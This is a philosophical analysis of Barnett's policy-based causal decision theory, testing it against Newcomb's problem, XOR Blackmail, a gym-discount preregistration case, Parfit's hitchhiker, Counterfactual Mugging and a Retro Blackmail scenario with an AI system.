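Newcomb's problem shows the effect of moving the intervention to the agent's policy. In Barnett's graph, arrows run from POLICY to the agent's act and to the psychologist's prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. A separate node, ACCURATE, represents whether the prediction is correct, and no arrow runs to it from POLICY. If the agent sets POLICY to "take one box", she is certain to take one box. The intervention doesn't affect ACCURATE, so the psychologist still has a 99% chance of being right and has probably predicted one-boxing and filled the box. If she sets POLICY to "take both", the box is probably empty. The formula gives $990,000 for the first policy and $11,000 for the second, so she takes one box.

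This does not mean that PCDT gives her control over everything in the past that correlates with her choice. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible psychologist finds out whether it does and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. He sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or if it has termites and she won't pay. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter will pay, because paying would be evidence that the house has no termites.

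Barnett thinks paying is irrational, since it does nothing about termites. His theory implies the same, because no arrow leads from the homeowner's policy to the termites. Let t be the chance that she has termites. Before any letter arrives, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of $1,000,000 × t. A policy of paying has the same expected loss from termites, but she also pays $1,000 whenever the house is clean, which adds $1,000 × (1 − t) to the expected loss, so she should refuse.

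The prediction and the termites are both in the past and correlated with what the agent does, but only the prediction is an effect of her policy. PCDT's verdict in the gym case depends on whether last year's form, like the prediction, is an effect of her policy.

Barnett treats the gym case like the termite case. In his graph, POLICY leads to the act, preregistration leads to the discount offer, and the act and the offer together determine the outcome. The agent has credence p that she preregistered, whether her policy is to sign or to refuse. Signing is therefore worth $(100p − 50), as it is under CDT, and for much the same reason. The two theories can disagree only when a policy has effects that don't run through the present act, and the policy in this graph has no such effects.

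The assumption that p is the same under both policies is doing a lot of work here. Barnett writes it as a set of ordinary conditional credences, although his formula calls for an intervention. The difference would matter if the agent believed, quite reasonably, that people who send in forms tend to be people who later sign up. Suppose she divides her credence among the four complete policies like this:

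| | Signs in 2018 | Refuses in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the form in 2017 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Did not send it | 0.11 | 0.69 |

Her credence that she sent the form is 0.2. If she conditions on being someone who signs, it rises to 0.19 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.63, and signing seems to be worth about $13. She would then join the gym because joining is evidence that she sent the form, which repeats the homeowner's mistake. Barnett's answer depends entirely on leaving out an arrow from POLICY to the form. Without that arrow, an intervention leaves her credence at 0.2, and signing has an expected loss of $30.

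MacDermott and colleagues' notation makes the choice easier to see. Each decision in their graphs has its own node for the rule that governs it, and an agent's policy is the collection of all her rules. They work only with single-decision problems, so the question of which rules to change doesn't come up. The gym case has two decisions and would need two rule nodes. Changing only the New Year's Day rule leaves the form as it was, but changing both rules changes the form too.

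They also describe an experiment that would, in principle, reveal the effects of a rule by assigning rules to agents at random. Experimenters could do this on New Year's morning with a large group of people who can't remember whether they preregistered. If half were assigned "sign" and half "refuse", about the same share of each half would turn out to have the discount. If the experimenters had instead assigned complete two-year policies at the start of 2017, everyone who was assigned "preregister and sign" and followed instructions would have the discount. The New Year's experiment supports the coarse calculation, and the two-year experiment supports the fine one. The PCDT formula doesn't determine which of them better represents what the agent is choosing.

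### Whether coarse policies are ad hoc

Barnett anticipates the complaint that he chose coarse policies to get the answer he wants. He says a critic could just as plausibly distinguish "preregister and sign" from "don't preregister but still sign" and list them separately in the POLICY node. If the agent remains certain that she follows her policy, including last year's part, then "preregister and sign" again ranks highest, p no longer affects the calculation, and the objection applies again.

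Barnett replies that the coarse division is only as contrived as the problem it comes from. The story stipulates that the agent is uncertain whether she preregistered, and he argues that this amounts to treating preregistering as independent of the policy she controls. He adds that if her policies are fine-grained enough to settle whether she preregistered, she can't be uncertain about it, which contradicts the story.

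This is partly right. Suppose she does use fine policies and settles on preregistering and signing. If she assumes that she follows her policy, she must now be certain that she sent the form. A minute ago her credence was 0.2, based on a vague memory and the lack of a receipt. Her decision has raised it to 1 without any new evidence. In the same way, she could assure herself that she locked the back door this morning by resolving to be the kind of person who locks doors.

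Barnett can't object to this just because a decision has changed a belief about the past, since the same thing happens when a PCDT agent decides to take one box. But the two cases specify different probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows how often the psychologist is right about each kind of person, so she knows how her credence about the box should vary with her policy. The gym case includes only a single number, p, with no indication that it varies with anything she might decide. The natural reading is that p is her credence about the form whichever act she chooses. On that reading, independence is part of the case, so ignoring it would change the case.

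But this defense works because the story stipulates independence, and uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough. Newcomb's problem is a counterexample within Barnett's own theory. Before she makes up her mind, an agent might think it equally likely that she will take one box or both. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

She is about as uncertain as she can be about what the psychologist predicted, but PCDT still treats the prediction as an effect of her policy. Her uncertainty about the prediction comes mostly from uncertainty about herself, and the same could be true of her uncertainty about the form in the gym case. If last year's act followed strictly from the complete policy she has always had, and she doesn't know which policy that is, then p is her credence that it was a policy of preregistering. She can therefore be uncertain about the form even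 though it depends completely on her policy.

More ordinary kinds of uncertainty don't establish independence either. She may have sent the form as a direct result of her policy and then forgotten, in which case her policy still caused her to send it. Or her policy may have required her to send it, and she may be unsure whether she did. Having that policy would then make it more likely, but not certain, that the gym has her form. Barnett's claim that fine policies exclude uncertainty depends on her being certain that she complied in the past. He builds this certainty into the critic's version of the theory, but the critic could drop it.

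In his conclusion, Barnett says he has assumed throughout that the agent's credences and utilities don't change, and he leaves open how PCDT would handle cases where they do. Elsewhere he wonders whether such cases need more than one POLICY node, as a related theory of Wolfgang Spohn's allows. The gym case may well be one of them. If the agent knew in 2017 whether she was sending a form and has since forgotten, her credences have changed in a way that ordinary learning doesn't explain. Since Barnett defines a policy by holding credences fixed, he could also have argued that each of the two years needs its own POLICY node, and that on New Year's Day she controls only the later one.

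That would be a principled reason, from within the theory itself, for using coarse policies. However, it applies only to agents who have forgotten. Someone who remembers that she missed the deadline has no break in her memory to justify a second node, yet she is just as unable to get the discount.

### An agent who knows she missed the deadline

Suppose the gym has checked its files and found no form, so p is 0. With coarse policies, this is the easiest version of the case, because signing brings a certain loss of $50 (100 × 0 − 50), so the agent refuses.

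Barnett's account of what his theory implies makes it harder. He concludes his discussion of the gym by saying that PCDT adheres to rational precommitment, the principle of behaving as though one had precommitted, only when the agent is not genuinely uncertain about her past acts. An agent with p = 0 is not uncertain. Preregistering was rational for her, and Barnett counts it as the precommitment here, so following the principle would mean behaving as though she had preregistered and signing up at full price.

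Barnett's reason for using coarse policies no longer applies either, because he derived them from the agent's uncertainty and she is now certain. If certainty makes fine policies available again, the best one is to preregister and sign, and she loses $50 by following it. The table compares the verdicts of the coarse formula with those of a theory that uses coarse policies only while the agent is uncertain.

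| Credence p | Value of signing | Coarse policies throughout | Fine policies when p is 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$50 | Refuse | Sign |
| 0.01 | −$49 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.2 | −$30 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.8 | +$30 | Sign | Sign |
| 1 | +$50 | Sign | Sign |

The top of the last column can't be right. An agent who is 99% sure that she missed the deadline refuses to sign, but she would sign if she became completely sure. She would also have reason to avoid finding out. If her credence is 0.2 and the gym offers to check its files for free, she can expect to sign whatever it finds, for an average loss of 0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $50 = $30. Without the check she refuses and loses nothing, so she should be willing to pay up to $30 to keep the gym from looking.

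Barnett may not have intended any of this. Strictly speaking, saying that PCDT follows the principle "only" when the agent is certain rules out following it when she is uncertain, but leaves open that some agents who are certain shouldn't follow it either. His formula also allows p = 0 in the coarse calculation. But he doesn't say which of the agents who are certain should follow the principle, and any restriction has to remove the problem in the gym case without changing how the theory handles Newcomb's problem.

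The principle is interesting only because it applies to people who know they made no commitment. In Newcomb's problem, the typical agent knows that she never bound herself to anything, yet under PCDT she should still take one box. Limiting the principle to agents who know that they precommitted would handle the gym case, where an agent who knows that she preregistered should obviously sign, but it would exclude the typical agent in Newcomb's problem.

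In Newcomb's problem, too, uncertainty about past acts doesn't have the effect that Barnett describes. Suppose that before the prediction, the agent had a chance to sign a contract under which she forfeits $2,000 if she takes both boxes, and that she can't remember whether she signed it. By Barnett's description, PCDT should no longer have her behave as though she had committed herself, but by his formula it still does. The policy of taking one box is still worth $990,000, and the policy of taking both is worth at most $11,000, however likely it is that she signed.

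So the description fails in both directions, because some agents who are certain about their past shouldn't act as though they had precommitted, such as the one who knows she missed the gym's deadline, and some who are uncertain should. The formula with coarse policies gets all of these cases right because it depends on whether the valuable thing is downstream of the present policy. Barnett would have done better to drop the remark about uncertainty and defend the missing arrow directly.

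### The armed robbery again

Barnett commits himself to the same kind of verdict elsewhere, so the problem at p = 0 is hard to dismiss as a slip in one sentence. In his discussion of Parfit's armed robbery, the woman who could have taken the drug, but who by some miracle survived without it, doesn't record the robber's license plate. She carries out the second part of the plan even though she knows she skipped the first.

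Barnett reaches this view while answering a different worry about policy-based theories. An agent who follows such a theory bases her decisions on the best kind of agent she could be, so she can never want to be someone who would act differently. A case in which an agent benefits from becoming irrational would seem to refute this, and Parfit offers the drug as such a case. Barnett denies that what the woman does after taking the drug is irrational. He suggests it looks irrational only to someone who holds the past fixed, as a CDT agent does.

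The opposing view is that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it. Parfit (2001) defends this view against David Gauthier, who at first held that if someone acquires a disposition because she reasonably believes it will make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it. Barnett agrees with Gauthier about the woman who takes the drug. But Gauthier's early principle does not cover the woman who survives without it, because it applies only to people who have acquired the disposition, and she never did. Barnett's verdict about her is therefore more extreme than the one Parfit was attacking.

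PCDT as Barnett formalizes it doesn't support that verdict. As the man drives off, the woman, who hasn't taken the drug, can either record his number or leave it, so the coarse policies are "record" and "leave". Neither policy affects whether she took the drug, and neither affects the man, since Barnett says that the drug was the only way she could signal her policy to him. Her family's chance of survival is therefore the same under both, and recording the number is better by the value of a greater chance of catching him. This holds whether or not she takes into account that she has already survived.

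Barnett's answer requires policies fine-grained enough to cover both the drug and the license plate, and the assumption that she follows the best policy in full. The best policy is then "Take the drug and leave the number", so she leaves the number. Barnett rejects this calculation in the gym case.

The two treatments are consistent if the rule is to use coarse policies for agents who are uncertain about their past and fine policies for agents who are certain. The gym agent is unsure about her form, while the woman knows that she didn't take the drug. But under the same rule, someone with p = 0 pays $600 for a membership worth $550. If Barnett rejects that result, he needs another explanation of why a known omission matters at the gym and not in the robbery, and he doesn't offer one. It seems much better to give up the claim about the license plate. He makes it informally, before defining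 PCDT, and the formal theory doesn't depend on it.

A small change to the story would make it reasonable to leave the number unrecorded. Suppose the man can tell to some extent what sort of person the woman is, and his probability of sparing the family is higher by d if she is the sort who would let him get away. An arrow now runs from her policy to his behavior. If the family's survival is worth $1,000,000 to her and recording the number is worth $1,000, then being someone who leaves it unrecorded is worth more as long as d is above 0.001, so even a slight ability to read her is enough. But in this version her restraint benefits her because he responds to it, and whether she ever had a drug to take makes no difference.

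### Ideal sequences of decisions

At the end of his thesis, Barnett lists three merits of PCDT, including that agents who follow it can carry out ideal sequences of decisions. This would be true in a strong sense if policies were fine, since the agent would always do today's part of the best sequence, but the claim has to be weaker for the coarse policies that Barnett needs in the gym case.

An agent who follows PCDT in both years sends the form in 2017, because it is free and she expects to sign up in 2018 if she has the discount. In 2018 she remembers sending it and signs up, which completes the ideal sequence and gains her $50. A CDT agent would do the same for the same reasons. If there is a one-in-ten chance that memory failure will leave them with a credence of only 0.01 that they sent the form, both agents will in effect follow the cautious strategy that Meacham's theory ranks $5 lower,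 and refuse to sign up whenever their memory fails, even though they have the discount. Giving up the $5 is reasonable if it keeps them from signing up on a credence of 0.01, but it means that a PCDT agent can follow the theory perfectly and still leave an ideal sequence unfinished.

PCDT does better than CDT when somebody foresees a later step and responds to it. Barnett's best example is Parfit's hitchhiker, whose ideal sequence is to promise the driver a reward and then pay it. A PCDT agent can complete this sequence, provided she evaluates her policy without assuming her rescue. Coarse policies suffice here because the policy "pay on arrival" affects the driver on its own.

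Coarse policies don't help when the value of each step in a sequence depends on the others and nobody is making predictions. One example is Satan's Apple, the case of the infinitely divided apple that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Barnett doesn't apply PCDT to it, but doing so with the coarse formula isn't hard. When Satan offers Eve a piece, her coarse policies are to accept that piece or to refuse it. Suppose the chances of her accepting the other pieces are the same under both policies, just as the chance that the gym agent sent her form is the same under both of hers. Then accepting is always slightly better, so Eve accepts every piece and loses her place in Eden, as she would under CDT.

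Eve's problem remains if her policy covers only the current and later pieces. At each offer she can do better by accepting the piece and planning to stop soon afterwards, and the same reasoning applies again when the time comes to stop. Meacham's theory permits her to stop after a hundred pieces because it evaluates her strategy as a whole, including the pieces she has already eaten. Eve can assume that she has followed the strategy so far, since she did eat the hundred pieces. The gym agent would also have to assume that she had followed her strategy, but she may never have sent the form.

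## When a policy is fixed and which past acts depend on it

Barnett's answer to the gym case works only if last year's form does not causally depend on the agent's policy. Causes come before their effects, so the form cannot depend on her present policy if she acquired that policy after the deadline. If she already had it when the form was due, the form might depend on it. His answer therefore depends partly on when a policy begins.

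### The earliest faithful implementation

On Barnett's proposal, the POLICY node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is the original source code, whether someone typed it into a file or scribbled it on a napkin, provided a causal chain connects it to the machine that runs it. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

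The proposal has to mention implementation because of a problem Hilary Greaves raised. In a deterministic universe, the initial state settles everything the agent will do, and someone who knew that state well enough could work out her policy from it. If the POLICY node stood for whatever first settles her policy, it would stand for the beginning of the universe, and all of history, including the form, would be downstream of her decision about the gym. Barnett replies that the initial state doesn't implement her procedure on any satisfactory account of implementation. One account he mentions, from David Chalmers, requires a physical system's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal structure. The early universe didn't have that structure, although it would eventually produce something that did.

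Barnett also excludes the agent's makers from what she controls. If a researcher wrote her code, she controls the code but not the researcher. This lets Barnett keep the intuition, which Schwarz also discusses, that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same if you had chosen differently. Many people think that giving up this intuition would cause problems for causal decision theory. Barnett can still hold that some more recent facts, such as a psychologist's prediction, would have been different.

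He admits in a footnote about the Smoking Lesion that the boundary is not sharp. Because the lesion influences whether Susan smokes, one might count it as part of her policy. Under PCDT, she should then not smoke, as though abstaining could rid her of the lesion. He thinks the lesion intuitively influences her policy rather than being part of it, but he finds the question of where to draw the line in general "worryingly arbitrary".

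### Two whiteboards

The proposal makes a difference in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two agents with the same decision algorithm must each cooperate or defect without communicating. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Barnett thinks this story is incomplete until we know how the agents came to share an algorithm, and he describes two possibilities.

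In one of Barnett's two stories, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build a machine that runs it. In the other, the professor only tells the students to design an agent that uses their favorite decision theory. The students don't talk to each other, but they happen to build machines that run the same algorithm. In both stories, Barnett assumes that the students never make mistakes.

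When the whole algorithm is written on the board, that writing is the earliest faithful implementation of each machine's procedure. It causes both machines' acts, so a policy of cooperating is worth 2 and a policy of defecting is worth 1. When the board has only an instruction, that instruction implements neither machine's procedure, so the POLICY node stands for one student's design and the other machine has its own policy. If the other machine cooperates with probability c, cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c), or 2c + 1. Barnett says only that his theory gives different recommendations in the two stories, but with these payoffs it recommends cooperating in the first and defecting in the second.

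That may seem odd, since the machines in both stories run the same algorithm and will do the same thing. His reason is that the students who received only an instruction could have preferred different decision theories, whereas infallible students who copy an algorithm could not have built different machines.

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which make this choice clearer by giving the agent's decision rule its own node. Intervening on an act removes the arrow from the rule to the act, so in Newcomb's problem the act provides no information about the prediction. To measure the effect of acts experimentally, someone would have to assign them at random in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Intervening on the rule leaves its outgoing arrows in place, so it changes both the act and the prediction.

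MacDermott and colleagues point out that intervening on a policy in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma can mean two things. The first is changing the physical result of compiling one agent's source code, which leaves the twin's policy unchanged because the two policies are separate effects of a common cause. The second is changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, which they treat as an intervention on a logical variable instead of a physical one. They classify theories like PCDT as causal and physical, and conclude that agents who follow them defect.

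Barnett avoids this conclusion in the first whiteboard story by moving the intervention back to the common cause. Both the writing on the board and the compiled program implement the agent's procedure, but the writing came earlier. So he can recommend cooperation without any logical variables.

### Retro Blackmail

Barnett thinks he and Soares and Fallenstein also disagree about when a policy is fixed in Retro Blackmail, a variant of their story about a researcher who blackmails a wealthy AI system with a virus. As before, the virus would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each, and the system can stop it by paying $100 million. In the variant, the researcher works from the system's original source code. After he obtains the code but before he decides whether to deploy the virus, the system can modify itself so that it will always refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and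 allows for it in his prediction.

Both sides agree that the system should modify itself. The researcher could then tell from the original code that it would do so, and he wouldn't deploy the virus. CDT advises against the modification. Let b be the probability that he deploys the virus. A modified system refuses to pay and has an expected loss of $150 million × b, while an unmodified one pays and has an expected loss of $100 million × b. The modification doesn't causally affect b, so according to CDT the system is better off without it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT system certain that the researcher will blackmail it would pay $49 million to prevent the modification, since losing $149 million is better than losing $150 million.

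They don't think choosing policies instead of acts would help, because the researcher is reasoning about a copy of the original code, and nothing the system does from its inception onwards can causally affect that copy. They conclude that decision theory has to account for logical connections as well as causal ones.

Barnett answers that the POLICY node represents the original code. This code is a common cause of the copy's behavior and the system's own, just as the agent's policy in Newcomb's problem is a common cause of the prediction and her act. The system loses nothing if its policy is to modify itself, but can expect to lose $100 million if its policy is to stay as it is and pay. He calls the opposing view incoherent because, he says, Soares and Fallenstein assume that the system's decision will be reflected in its original code but deny that its choice of policy influences that code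 at all.

"Incoherent" seems too strong. Their conclusion follows if the policy dates from when the system starts running, but Barnett dates it from when the code was written, before the system made any decisions. This gives him the verdict everyone wants, but he has to accept that the system's present choice influences what was already in the file. Anyone who accepts influence that far back for source code can't reject it for a year-old gym form just because the form is in the past.

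### Three ways of missing the deadline

There are various reasons why the gym agent might not have sent the form, and they have different implications for when her policy began.

Suppose she changed her decision procedure in November 2017. Until then she ignored every offer that wouldn't benefit her until the following year, and since then she has followed PCDT. The gym stopped accepting forms at the end of October. Her brain didn't implement her present procedure until after that deadline, so her policy can't have affected whether she submitted the form, and signing is worth $(100p − 50). Barnett therefore has a principled reason to hold the form fixed for this agent, even if she knows she missed the deadline, in which case p is 0 and she refuses. The objection also seems to be about this sort of person, who was irrational last year and wants to act rationally now.

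Alternatively, she may have made a careless mistake. Suppose she has followed PCDT since she was a student, and last year she filled in the form, addressed the envelope and left it on a train. Her policy is older than the deadline, so Barnett can't use the policy's date to rule out an arrow from it to the form.

He might look for a reason in the word "faithfully". Someone who leaves envelopes on trains arguably doesn't faithfully implement a procedure that requires her to post them. But then her policy would begin only after her most recent mistake, which may have been this morning. That would resolve the gym case, but hardly anyone would have a policy old enough to influence a prediction made last Friday. For PCDT to apply to people, a faithful implementation must allow some errors. The question doesn't arise in the whiteboard stories because the students in them are infallible.

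She may also have followed the same procedure all along and made no mistake, but never heard about the offer. Her policy is again older than the deadline, but someone who hasn't heard of a form won't send it in, whatever she would do about gym memberships on New Year's Day. Much the same is true if she had good evidence that the offer was a scam, since on most sensible policies she would ignore it. Changing her policy from "refuse" to "sign" therefore doesn't affect whether she sent in the form, and signing is still worth $(100p − 50).

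So the form can depend on her policy only if the policy began before the deadline, and even then it might not. It would also be strange to give opposite advice to the agent who never saw the offer and the agent who lost the envelope. At p = 0.2, both have a one-in-five chance of a discount, and neither can change that now.

### An agent who changes her procedure after the prediction

Dating a policy from the agent's latest change of procedure works well for the gym agent who reformed in November, but it has a serious drawback in Newcomb's problem. In the version that Barnett quotes, the psychologist makes his prediction on a Friday and the agent chooses on the following Monday. Suppose that she follows CDT until Saturday, when she reads Barnett's thesis, finds it convincing and adopts PCDT. She first implemented her present procedure on Saturday, so Friday's prediction isn't an effect of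 her policy. Under PCDT, she should then treat the contents of the opaque box as fixed and take both boxes, as she would under CDT, even though PCDT's main attraction is that it recommends one-boxing.

If the psychologist is also 99% accurate about recent converts, any converts who take one box still end up far richer on average than those who take both. To be this accurate, he would have to predict a person's conversion from something like her temperament or the books on her desk, neither of which implements PCDT.

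The story explicitly allows for predictions of this kind. The psychologist may have studied the agent's childhood, for example, or found a gene that predetermines her choice. If he relied only on the gene, even an agent who adopted PCDT years ago has a problem, because her policy did not influence his prediction. The gene caused both, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. To justify the arrow from policy to prediction in his graph, Barnett has to assume that the psychologist examined something the agent's policy had influenced.

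Soares and Fallenstein describe the same limitation in CDT agents that can rewrite themselves. At any time t, such an agent would rewrite itself to do well in all Newcomblike problems that begin after t, but it would still do badly in those that began before t. They consider this a serious weakness because anyone with the agent's original source code can put the agent in a problem that began in its past.

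Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, is more willing to accept a limit of this kind. He wants to test decision theories roughly as pharmacologists test drugs, by asking how well agents would do if they adopted each one. The test starts once an agent can adopt a decision theory, so no theory she adopts can influence a prediction made before she was born. He thinks such a case tests whatever produced the agent, which he calls an "agent generator", and not her rationality. So if a predictor had read the professor's whiteboard before either student built a machine, Greene would presumably not count the prediction as an effect of a machine's decision theory, though Barnett would count it as an effect of the machine's policy.

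Greene's test gives a better result for the agent who converts on Saturday. She could have adopted PCDT before Friday, so the test can start before the prediction, and agents who one-box do best. But the gym agent who reformed in November could also have adopted PCDT before the October deadline. If her test starts that early, the best theory has her send the form and then sign, and the original objection returns. Greene doesn't discuss the gym case, and another part of his method supports the opposite answer, because he requires agents' credences to match the real chances, and agents with a well-calibrated credence of 0.2 lose money on average by signing.

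He finds a related gap in David Gauthier's early theory. In Greene's formulation, an agent should perform an act if following a plan that includes it maximized expected utility at some earlier time. But Gauthier doesn't specify which earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if that time is before the prediction and both if it is after. At the gym, the best plan before the deadline is to preregister and sign, but after the deadline, whether to sign depends on p. One-boxers therefore can't get the answers they want by choosing an early time for every problem or a late time for every problem, because an early time gives the wrong answer at the gym and a late time gives two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

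### When signers are likelier to have sent the form

Suppose the agent had the policy before the deadline, and the form depends to some extent on the policy. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from Barnett. "Signers" are agents whose policy is to sign when they can't remember whether they preregistered, and "refusers" are agents whose policy is to refuse.

| | Her credence that she is one | Chance that she sent the form |
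|---|---|---|
| Signer | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| Refuser | 2/3 | 0.3 |

Her overall credence that she sent the form is

p = 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.4

Refusing is worth $0 under either theory. Under CDT, the probability p that she sent the form is 0.4 whichever act she considers. Signing is therefore worth 100 × 0.4 − 50 = −$10, so she refuses. If the graph for PCDT has an arrow from POLICY to the form, setting POLICY to "sign" raises p to 0.6. Signing is then worth 100 × 0.6 − 50 = +$10, so she signs.

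The argument for signing is the same as the argument for one-boxing. By choosing to sign, she chooses to be, and to have been, the kind of agent who probably sent the form. Signers gain $10 on average, and refusers gain nothing. CDT's case for refusing is also weaker than its case for two-boxing, because two-boxing is better whatever is in the opaque box, while refusing is worse if she sent the form. If s is her credence that she is a signer, then under CDT the expected value of signing is $(30s − 20), which is −$10 when s is 1/3 but +$10 when s is 1. So if she became certain that she was going to sign, CDT would recommend signing.

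It is still hard to believe that she can improve her chance of a discount by deciding to join. The average gains don't show that she can. Non-smokers in the Smoking Lesion get less cancer on average than smokers, but Barnett doesn't think this gives Susan a reason to abstain. The important question is whether the agent's policy influenced the form, and the numbers in the table can't settle it because they fit more than one causal explanation.

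Organized people may be more likely both to send in forms and to sign up for gyms. In a mechanised graph, the rule she followed for the form and the rule she follows on New Year's Day would then have a common cause. Changing only the New Year's Day rule leaves the chance that she sent in the form at 0.4, so she should refuse under both PCDT and CDT. But this assumes that being organized influences her policy and isn't part of it. If it is part of her policy, signing is worth +$10 instead of −$10, so Barnett's difficulty about where to draw the line affects whether she should sign under PCDT.

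Alternatively, a single procedure may have produced both acts, as the algorithm on the professor's whiteboard controls both machines. But the two machines face the same problem, so changing what the algorithm prescribes for that problem changes what both of them do. The gym agent faced one problem in 2017 and faces a different one now. There are two ways to replace her procedure with one that prescribes signing on New Year's Day. One is to pick a new procedure from all those that prescribe signing, in proportion to how likely she thinks each one is. The chance that the new procedure led her to send the form is then 0.6. The other is to change only what her procedure prescribes for New Year's Day, which keeps the chance at 0.4. Barnett's coarse value "sign" is compatible with both replacements.

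Changing only the one prescription seems better. One-boxing requires nothing more, because the psychologist is interested in what the agent would do in the problem she actually faces. Functional decision theory's main equation similarly changes only the agent's output for her present input. Barnett could also safely date policies earlier than he does. If the Saturday convert's policy included the older disposition that led her to accept PCDT, she could take one box, and the same rule wouldn't give anyone control over their gym form.

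He has some reason to resist this. He observes that people usually decide between one-boxing and two-boxing using principles that also apply to other problems. The prescriptions of a decision procedure can be connected, and changing one line of source code can change many outputs. An agent who went from refusing to signing might have to adopt a different principle, and that principle might have led her to send the form. But the intervention doesn't have to produce a natural or elegant procedure. A program with a special exception for 1 January is possible, and that should be enough, since Barnett wants the POLICY node to stand for something physical.

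Spohn's theory in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* would make it easier to treat the two years separately. Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should one-box, using models in which an agent's decision situation, made up of her beliefs, desires and intentions, is a cause of her act. As Barnett explains it, the decision node in Newcomb's problem causes both the act and the prediction. Spohn insists there is no backwards causation, even though a simplified version of his graph has an arrow from the act to the prediction. Since his graphs can have several decision nodes, last year's form could be an effect of only an earlier node. Barnett believes his own theory is equivalent to Spohn's, but Barnett's formal treatment has a single POLICY node.

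Changing only the New Year's Day prescription would affect the form in one kind of case. Suppose that in 2017 the agent expected to forget whether she had preregistered, wondered whether she would sign anyway, and was more likely to fill in the form if she thought she would. She was then predicting her own later choice, much as the psychologist does, so the form depended on what she would do in exactly her present situation. With the numbers in the table, a one-boxer should sign and a two-boxer should refuse. But most people who fill in a form expect to remember it and don't consider what they would do if they forgot. An agent like that should refuse, because her decision about the form didn't depend on how she would choose now.

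## Whether the agent may use what she learns about her past

In the gym example, p is the agent's credence on New Year's Day, given what she remembers and what she has found in her desk. In the third chapter of his thesis, Barnett adopts a rule that may stop her from using that credence. Under the rule, a PCDT agent evaluates her policies without conditioning on some of her observations, which may include evidence about last year's form.

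### The Curious Benefactor

The rule applies to anything the agent observes after her policy begins and before she acts. If she sees a variable's value in that period, she should still evaluate each policy as though chance had yet to settle the value, using the probabilities from before she looked. Barnett calls this the veil of ignorance. She remembers what she saw and uses it to look up what her policy prescribes, but not to decide which policy is best.

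He introduces the rule with the Curious Benefactor, a case adapted from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 puzzle, Counterfactual Mugging. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will ask the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he will give her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $5 on tails. The coin lands tails. He then explains all this to her and asks for the $5.

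CDT and evidential decision theory both have the agent condition on everything she has observed. Given tails, paying is worth −$5 and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. PCDT's formula leaves the matter open. Her policy was in place before the toss, so she can either hold the coin at tails or let it vary. If she lets it vary, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

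and the policy of refusing is worth $0. Behind the veil she lets it vary, so she hands over the $5.

Barnett admits that CDT and evidential decision theory need no extra principle to get an answer here, which puts his theory at a disadvantage, and he considers two objections to the principle he adds. One is that a swindler could toss a coin until it landed tails and then collect $5 from every PCDT agent he met. Barnett replies that this would be a different decision problem, in which PCDT would not recommend paying. That is true if the agent knows what the swindler is doing, but the prize is so large that a slight doubt is enough to make her pay. Suppose that before the toss she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he will play honestly, and otherwise expects him to keep tossing until he gets tails. The policy of paying is then worth 0.0001 × $499,997.50 − 0.9999 × $5, or about $45,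 so she pays even though she is 99.99% sure he is cheating her.

The other objection is that only the actual world matters. The coin landed tails, and it seems irrational to give up money because of what would have happened if it had landed heads. Barnett thinks she should pay anyway, but he concedes that he has no compelling argument for this in the Curious Benefactor case. He bases his argument for the veil on the desert case instead.

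### Parfit's Hitchhiker

In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the driver rescues the agent only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 in the city, so being someone who would pay reduces her expected loss from $990,000 to $10,990.

These figures describe her prospects in the desert, but when she has to pay, she knows she is in the city. If she conditions on having been rescued, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her nothing, whether she intervenes on her act or on her policy. So a PCDT agent who used all her evidence would refuse, and the driver would leave her in the desert. To be rescued, she must both intervene on her policy and, once safely in the city, keep giving weight to the possibility of dying in the desert.

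Barnett therefore regards the veil as a virtue, because it lets an agent give credible assurances without any device to hold her to them. A defender of CDT might ask why this ability should count as part of rationality. Barnett answers that promising the reward and then paying it is the path of decisions that makes the agent's life go best.

This answer doesn't help with the Curious Benefactor. The hitchhiker survives in the same course of events in which she pays, but nobody ever both pays the benefactor and receives his prize. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent's life goes best if she keeps her $5. The two cases also have different causal graphs, because the agent's policy affects whether she is rescued but not how the coin lands. Someone could therefore accept that the agent should ignore facts that depend on her policy, as the hitchhiker does, and still let her take account of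 the coin.

The benefactor's game and the hitchhiker's case look alike in advance. An agent who heard about the game before the toss would be glad to sign a contract committing her to pay on tails, much as the hitchhiker would be glad to sign one in the desert. A defender of CDT agrees with this, but denies that someone who never signed should behave as though she had.

### Whether ignoring a known fact can be rational

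When the hitchhiker pays, she violates a very plausible principle, which *Can you control the past?* takes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what payoff each option would give her should choose the option with the highest payoff. It is hard to say what she could be aiming at if she knowingly takes less.

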